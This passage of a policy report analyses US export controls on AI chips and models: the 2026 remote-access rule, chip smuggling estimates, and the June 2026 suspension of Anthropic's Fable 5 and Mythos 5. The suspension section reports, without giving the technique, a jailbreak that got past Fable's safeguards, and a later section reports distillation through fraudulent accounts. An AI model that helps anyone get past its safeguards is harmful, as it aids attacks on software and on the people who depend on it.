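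The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The bureau decides applications case by case.

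The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note. A chip's total processing performance is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, which gives it about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s.

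That is a low limit, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A company could try renting 20,000 H100s from 27 data centres, staying under the threshold at each. But the bureau adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, and training a single model requires chips to work closely together. Running a finished model is easier to split up, because different data centres can serve different users.

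The rule also covers chips that reached a data centre for a permitted purpose. If the operator later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one, or they may "face future export restrictions". The United States can't easily take chips back from a data centre in Malaysia, but it can refuse to supply more. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

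The rule also extends licensing to advanced chips bound for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), because the bureau thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones and keeps more of the region's chips with firms that the United States can regulate at home.

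The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may punish them with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. It can also ban exports to the people and companies involved. The threat resembles FATF's lists, except that the American government decides alone rather than jointly with other members after a published review. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the measure.

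The announcement came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The former executive reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of deals between the two companies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

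The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea behind it. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already reported a draft that officials might share with industry in September. Unusually, the bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the final rule.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Cloud companies now have to do for chips much of what banks do for money. A cloud company knows who pays for an account, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. From this, it can work out the largest training run the customer could have done. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit values common in training, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. The total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

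The provider can't easily tell whether a customer used the operations to train one large model or to answer questions for millions of people, and cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data. This makes one of the rule's exemptions hard to police. Data centres don't need a licence to serve Chinese companies' commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, but someone has to check that the chips aren't training a language model instead.

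Identity checks are simpler. A cloud company that copied the banks' method would ask a large new customer for its registration papers, find out who ultimately owns it and compare those names with official lists. It would then watch whether the customer's use fitted its stated business. If a furniture retailer rented 5,000 chips for two months, the provider should ask why. The November rule requires data centres to investigate customers' direct and indirect ownership.

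The United States used to know little about the Chinese customers of American cloud companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that these companies faced no limits on how much compute they rented to Chinese customers, and if they tracked the amount, they did not publish it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs identity checks even to find out how people are getting around its existing controls.

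A determined buyer can get around export controls by using a front company. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made chips for Huawei, a customer it was not allowed to supply, through a Chinese proxy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that TSMC made about 3 million dies, with the computing power of roughly a million H100s, and attributes the failure to a lack of basic due diligence. TSMC is one of the most sophisticated companies in the world, and it had far fewer customers to check than a cloud provider has.

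A cloud customer can also pass its access on to someone else. A company in Thailand, for example, might rent 5,000 chips under its own name and let a laboratory in Beijing use them, much as offshore crypto exchanges pose as ordinary customers of licensed ones. The rule covers such indirect access, but whether it applies depends on what the supplier knows. American export law treats deliberately ignoring warning signs as knowledge, but prosecutors would still have to show that the supplier did this.

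The United States has fewer gatekeepers to supervise than FATF does, since five companies own most of the compute. But each customer can be worth far more to these companies than to a bank. The bank in the earlier example gave up only $500 a year by closing an exporter's account. A provider with a $500 million contract would need to expect a much larger penalty before it turned the customer away.

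Nvidia has acted as a gatekeeper too. A week before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company was requiring rental partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese customers. Nvidia then warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Some of that business may move elsewhere, since existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

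Checks on cloud customers miss anyone who owns their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a cloud provider could in principle cut them off. Google and SpaceX own the data centres they use to train their models, so a government would have to regulate them directly or, if they were abroad, threaten to restrict their supply of new chips. A government or company that quietly bought several thousand chips for its own data centre would also escape these checks, unless the seller reported the purchase or the chips could transmit their location.

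### Chips that reached China anyway

Smuggling estimates have risen as researchers have found more evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The second estimate covers a longer period and counts computing power instead of chips, so the two are closer than they appear.

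According to Epoch AI, indictments and investigative reports alone suggest that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China. It says this is about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of roughly 1.2 million. Under the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about 35% of China's compute. The low and high estimates would put the share at about 19% and 57%, so the scale of smuggling is very uncertain.

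Trade statistics provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks this pattern is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

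C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found in Chinese procurement records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The number is far below Epoch AI's estimate, but most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, so they were among the users it was most important to stop.

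AIAIAI.FYI reports a more recent SemiAnalysis figure of over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 uses about 0.7 kilowatts, and a data centre needs roughly twice that per chip to cover cooling and other equipment. If the figure covers whole data centres and all the chips are H100s, it amounts to about 1.1 million chips. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the total computing power could be higher than this suggests.

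Renting may have become more important than smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a *South China Morning Post* story, put China's rented foreign compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that was in October, before the new rule.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
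| Legal purchases and Chinese production | About 1.2 million | Total by end of 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total by end of 2025 |
| Rented abroad | About 1 million | 2026 |
| Huawei's new chips | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Nvidia's new chips, for comparison | 23 million | 2026 |

Nvidia makes so many chips that a small smuggled share matters a great deal to the country receiving it. Even a system that tracked 97% of Nvidia's 2026 output would miss about 690,000 H100-equivalents. If smugglers obtained all of these, they would have the equivalent of over three-quarters of what Huawei makes in a year.

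### How far behind China remains

Despite these leaks, China has much less compute than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units to work out how much heat, and therefore how much computing, the buildings could handle. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside.

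Cottier and Bye estimate the Huawei site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site is probably one of the largest in China, though they think two others may match or slightly exceed it.

China doesn't seem to be short of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. So China has 43% of the American capacity for data centres of all kinds but, on Epoch AI's figures, only about 14% of the AI compute. Chips are the most likely reason for the difference.

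Huawei is the main domestic substitute. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia now has much faster chips than the H100. Huawei's total output of compute is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's chip production. About a third of its 2026 chips (510,000) depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory that is easier to get. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling ten times as much memory as China produced that year would raise it only to about 11%.

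Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. Their forecast depends largely on China remaining unable to buy or build the newest lithography machines. The comparison also assumes that raw calculating speed is what matters. Some tasks depend more on how quickly a chip can read its memory, and Epoch AI thinks the best version of Huawei's chip may match Nvidia's B300 per dollar on that measure.

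DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has tried to switch to Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using them had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model and that the company still ran its models mostly on Western hardware. But in December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is easier than training a new one on them, so this is weaker evidence that DeepSeek could do without Nvidia altogether.

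The shortage's effect on Chinese models is less clear. They have stayed close behind American ones with perhaps a seventh of the compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes this to smuggled chips, rented chips and training on the outputs of American models, and notes that Washington and the American laboratories acted against all three in November. If Parekh's explanation is right, the gap should widen during 2027. If it doesn't, Chinese developers were probably getting more out of their own chips than the hardware figures suggest.

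### What the United States has asked for in return

Almost all of this policy aims to deny chips to a rival. A club that wanted to spread safety rules would instead have to offer the same chips to countries that adopted the rules and refuse them to those that didn't.

If the United States withholds its best chips from China whatever China does about AI safety, China has no reason to adopt an American safety rule to get them. In the earlier test, (p − q) × L > C, the chance of exclusion is then the same whether China refuses (p) or complies (q), so the left side is zero however badly China wants the chips.

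The United States has sometimes been willing to trade access to chips. SemiAnalysis recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of crucial supply-chain materials. Both governments therefore treated access to chips as something to bargain with, but the deal was over materials.

The diffusion framework of January 2025 came closest to trading access for rules. It was meant to give advanced chips to destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The conditions mainly concerned keeping chips and model weights from unauthorized users, and would not have required a government to test its own developers' models for dangerous abilities. Because the bureau never enforced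 the framework, nobody found out how many governments would have accepted even these conditions.

The November 2026 rule presses third countries to help stop evasion, but no American chip rule so far appears to have made a country's access depend on whether it regulates the safety of the models built there.

Such an offer might work well on many third countries, because they have no good substitute for the chips. Huawei can't make enough for China, let alone for Malaysia or Brazil. To illustrate with invented numbers, if access to new chips is worth 1% of a country's GDP and refusing a safety rule carries a 50% chance of losing it, the expected loss from refusing is 0.5% of GDP. Complying might cost a country with data centres but no frontier developers only 0.05% of GDP, so it would readily agree. For a country with its own developer, complying might cost 0.4%, so it would still agree, but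 with little to gain.

Now suppose both countries think there is a 20% chance of losing access even if they comply. Complying then protects only 0.3% of GDP. The country with no frontier developers still agrees, but the one with a developer now refuses, even though its rules matter more for safety.

A government in Southeast Asia could reasonably put that chance at 20% or higher. Since January 2025 the United States has announced a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, eased restrictions on some sales to China, and then imposed licence requirements on five countries that were not under an arms embargo. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

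## The June 2026 suspension of two American AI models

The United States can't easily take back chips it has already sold, but a developer can cut customers off from a hosted model immediately. In June 2026 the American government forced a developer to do this, in the first known use of export controls against particular frontier models.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against attack.

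Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards). Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government finally gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

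At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States, including its own foreign staff. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

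| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | A few Glasswing partners |
| From the evening of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| From 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved American institutions |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about others |

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, report malicious use to officials, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

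### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could turn Fable into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials reportedly also worried that a group linked to China might use the jailbreak to gain access to Mythos's abilities.

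Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such findings, arguing that new releases would essentially halt if officials applied the same standard across the industry.

Anthropic later tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one vulnerability, and all eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce that exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

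Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw the Amazon report because Anthropic showed it to her, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. If she and Anthropic are right, the shutdown did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model. Officials could still reasonably fear that somebody would find a worse jailbreak, which Anthropic thinks will probably happen eventually.

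### Why a user in Chicago counted as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement starts immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. The government had used such letters to block chip sales to China.

American law also recognises "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer, the law can treat this as an export to France, even if the engineer never leaves California. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

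Applying this to Fable was a stretch. A French customer in Chicago gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or code. The bureau had long advised that remote use of software was not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for Canadians too.

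Commerce could argue that a model's answers reveal the technology, because a rival can collect enough of them to train a similar model (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the deemed-export rule does not cover the runnable version of a program, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could instead treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

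In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework plausible on its face, though he too doubted that remote use was an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question. Anthropic had obeyed within five hours, which suggests that a government can use a hosted model as a chokepoint even when its legal authority is doubtful.

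### Quick to withdraw, hard to aim

SWIFT could disconnect particular Iranian banks because it knew which banks they were. Anthropic could not block users by citizenship in the same way, because neither an internet address nor a payment card shows it. A Canadian in Chicago and an American in Toronto may each look like a local customer. Business customers also build models into their own products, so some requests reach Anthropic from another company's software, and Anthropic may know nothing about the person typing.

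Restricting access to a model by country is easier than restricting it by nationality, and restricting it by organisation is easier still. Axios reports that Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. The letter of 26 June listed the institutions that could use Mythos and let their foreign employees use it too, so Anthropic did not have to check anyone's nationality. A club could probably exclude a country's large companies from a hosted model in the same way. Excluding the country's individual citizens would require identity checks like those banks make, and a determined user could still borrow someone else's account.

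Anthropic could not limit the exclusion to outsiders, so Americans lost the models as well. The suspension therefore badly failed to meet Nordhaus's condition that excluding outsiders should do little harm to a club's members.

Most outsiders probably lost little. Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available, so ordinary users had to use the next best model for less than three weeks. The loss was greater for companies that had just rebuilt their software around Fable, and for security teams that wanted to use Mythos to find flaws before attackers did.

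### The allies at Évian

The leaders of the G7 met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. The day before the summit began, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, but thought countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify.

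French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies might lose value if they could switch off access like a light, and promised more money for French AI. He also asked the United States to share its models with other democracies.

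G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, which G7 countries could use to strengthen their cyber defences (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). They also agreed to share data and work towards common standards for assessing models (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026). These steps could have been the start of a club with a common test and access for those who accepted it.

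But the United States adopted the phrase "trusted partners" without the shared decision-making. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed Mythos for "certain trusted partners". He alone chose them, and all were American. On 1 July the European Commission was still hoping to get Mythos through talks with Anthropic, though it had access to a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)). The White House now runs a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies models before their public release. How it works is unclear to outsiders, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The plan from Évian doesn't appear to have become an agreement between governments.

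### Has anyone left?

The June suspension looks like a good test of whether using a chokepoint drives others to build around it, since it was sudden and hit close allies. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that it did great damage. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in 2013, and he remembers the search for European alternatives that followed. The distrust from that episode has lasted, which supports his argument, but the precedent is less persuasive as evidence that others will leave American technology, since European governments were still complaining in 2026 about how much they relied on it.

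Kerry also counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own in 2026, though many of the projects probably began before June. The European Commission had already announced its latest plans to reduce dependence on foreign technology earlier in June.

In August, GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) described widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models that were close to the frontier. GPPi doesn't attribute this trend to the suspension. Worry about sudden cutoffs would be a good reason for a company to choose a model it can download, but so would saving money.

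Governments continued to take part in American projects. The EU and several European states joined the American-led Pax Silica within about two weeks of the shutdown. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

There is plenty of evidence that allies disliked the suspension, but little that they have moved their business. Six months is a short time to build a frontier model, and usage figures would not show cheaper precautions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Canadian company would lose $1 million if its main model disappeared for 18 days, and that keeping its software ready to run on another model costs $30,000 a year. If the backup would prevent the whole loss, it is worth paying for once the company puts the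 yearly chance of such a cutoff above 3%. The company might send the backup almost no traffic unless a cutoff happened.

That backup could be American, since the June order affected only one company's models. But an American backup became less reliable two weeks later, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If officials can restrict every American developer, a foreign company needs a model from another country or one that runs on its own computers.

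The overuse argument may also help explain why the suspension was so short. Several news outlets suggested that officials feared foreign competitors would gain while a leading American model was offline. The government has not confirmed this. If it is true, the fear of losing customers limited the use of the chokepoint before many had left.

### Nothing to comply with

Canada had no way to regain access to Fable comparable to the action plan that got Monaco off FATF's grey list. It hadn't broken any rule, and no rule it could pass would have restored access. Anthropic's promises to the American government ended the suspension. As with China and chips, the threat of losing access gave Canada a reason to look for another supplier, but not to adopt a safety rule.

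Even the American side had published no standard. On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he had used, whether he had applied them to other models and what would restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). When Lutnick relented, he kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law.

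The suspension is still of some use to a future club, because it showed that a government with jurisdiction over a developer can get a hosted model withdrawn in an evening, before any outsider can copy its weights. But a club would still have to agree on what outsiders must do to keep their access, and the United States did not consult even its closest allies.

### Choosing who may use new models

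An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government previews of frontier models and explicitly ruled out creating a mandatory licence. After 12 June, developers had reason to doubt how voluntary the previews were. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, told the government who they were, and waited until 8 July for approval of a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but someone familiar with the June dispute had also described a de facto licensing regime to Axios.

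By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). In August it showed developers a framework for reviewing models before release, but did not publish it. The public does not know which models the framework covers, what thresholds it sets or who the trusted partners are (Fortune, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Officials had left out open-weight models but told companies they were considering adding them (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

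Even Britain could not count on early access. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The administration dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). British testers had lost and regained early access within about three weeks, without Britain changing any of its rules.

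## Open-weight models, copying and the movement of researchers

Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos in an evening because it had kept their weights private. If it had published the weights, the Commerce Secretary's letter would have come too late to stop others from running the models. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers.

### Why nobody can withdraw a published model

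The weights are a large file. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. At half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive. A fast office connection can copy it in about three hours at almost no cost, whereas training such a model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months.

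Most people download models from a few hub-like websites. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). A government could order such a site to remove a model, but anyone who already had the file could keep using it and pass it on.

Someone who already has a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it after being excluded, and loses little more than updates and later models. The publisher also cannot monitor requests or answers, because the model runs on the user's own computers. As with a self-held cryptocurrency wallet, there is no intermediary controlling access.

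A club can still put pressure on the developer before publication. Afterwards it can mainly act on the chips.

### Running a large model takes many chips

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1.4-terabyte model needs at least 18 of them just to hold the weights. An operator would probably use 24 (three standard servers of eight) to leave room for users' requests. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the 24 would cost $72 an hour, which a university or a criminal gang could afford.

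Serving a whole country would take far more chips. If each group of 24 chips can answer 500 people at once, a service with a million simultaneous users would need 2,000 groups, or 48,000 chips. That is more than half the estimated capacity of Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia.

Chip controls can thus limit how widely a country uses an open-weight model, but they do little to stop a small, determined group from using it. They are better suited to pressuring a government that cares about its economy than to keeping a dangerous ability from criminals.

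Smaller models weaken the limit because they can run without a data centre. Developers often publish them alongside the large ones, and users can also shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now run these reduced versions on consumer hardware. They are less capable than the originals.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

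To measure the lag, researchers combine scores from many benchmarks into one index, find when a closed model first reached a given level, and count the months until an open-weight model matched it. If a closed model first scored 150 in January and an open-weight model matched it in April, the lag at that level is three months.

In October 2025 Epoch AI used this method to estimate an average lag of about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. The second estimate may be the better guide now that the leading open-weight models are Chinese, although it includes some early models that were much further behind.

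Both estimates are older than the models of mid-2026. In July, the risk analysts RANE (2026) wrote that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was almost as proficient as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given the first version of Mythos to selected organisations in April. This suggests a lag of about three months for an ability that worries governments a great deal, but finding vulnerabilities is only one part of an attack.

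The measured lag probably understates the real one. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, which raises its scores more than it improves the model's performance on unfamiliar work. The leading American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best closed models than a comparison with released ones would show.

Even so, a lag of a few months leaves a club with little to withhold from ordinary users. In the invented example in the first section, the club could not make the outsider comply once a substitute covered more than 88% of its access, however reliably the club punished refusal. If a free model does 90% of what the newest hosted model does for a country's businesses, cutting them off from the hosted one is a weak threat. It is a stronger threat to a security team that needs to find flaws before attackers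 do, since a few months may matter a lot to that team.

### A given ability gets cheaper quickly

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $130 today would cost $10 in a year and about 77 cents in two. The price of some abilities has fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

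These are the costs of running models, and low running costs do not help an outsider much with the cost of training the next frontier model. Gomes similarly argues that a country that can run someone else's model cheaply has not gained the ability to train one or adapt it to its own institutions.

For running models, though, the trend shortens how long exclusion matters. China has about a seventh of the American compute. If the computing needed for a fixed ability also fell 13-fold a year, in about nine months China could use today's abilities as widely as the United States can now (13^0.76 ≈ 7). The United States would have better models by then, so the gap would remain.

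Nine months is probably too optimistic for China. Some of the fall in cost comes from newer chips that China cannot freely buy, and some comes from sellers cutting their margins, which doesn't reduce the amount of computing needed.

A dangerous ability that costs $1 million per use when it first appears would cost about $77,000 after a year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three. Keeping it from outsiders at the start gives defenders perhaps a year or two in which few people can afford it. That time is valuable if they use it to fix the software the model could attack, but a club could not expect to keep the ability to itself for a decade.

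### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to send out its model's answers, and rivals can train their own models on them (distillation). Companies regularly use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is over developers who use it on a competitor's model without permission.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 shows how well copying a model can work. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model in two separate ways and tested each version on a difficult mathematics competition. The version that learned by trial and error scored 47%. The version that learned from about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, scored 72.6%. That was close to R1's own 79.8%, and it didn't require the compute-intensive search for good solutions that R1 had gone through.

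Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress. These companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and they may have missed some accounts or counted some ordinary use.

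MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times as many examples as the small model learned from in DeepSeek's experiment, so distillation could plausibly explain a good part of MiniMax's skill at reasoning and programming. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of what the small model learned from, so Claude's answers can explain only a little of what DeepSeek's models can do, unless most of DeepSeek's activity went unnoticed.

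Distillation also does not replace the first, most expensive stage of training, when a model learns from trillions of words. If each of the 16 million exchanges came to 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), they would total 48 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 300 times as many. A developer needs a capable model and plenty of chips before it can learn much from a rival's answers.

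Nobody has measured how far behind the Chinese developers would be without distillation. I would guess from these figures that distillation does more to shorten their lag than to create their underlying ability.

### Researchers carry knowledge too

Researchers know things that a model's answers don't reveal, such as which training methods failed and why. Leading researchers are also concentrated in a few places. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field.

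| Top fifth of AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China rose from about 38% to 60% in three years, assuming nearly everyone working in China also studied there. The figures are now old, and because they are based on conference papers, they leave out many people at companies that publish little.

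Most of this change probably came from people who never left China, since those who settled in the United States have tended to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's authors found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

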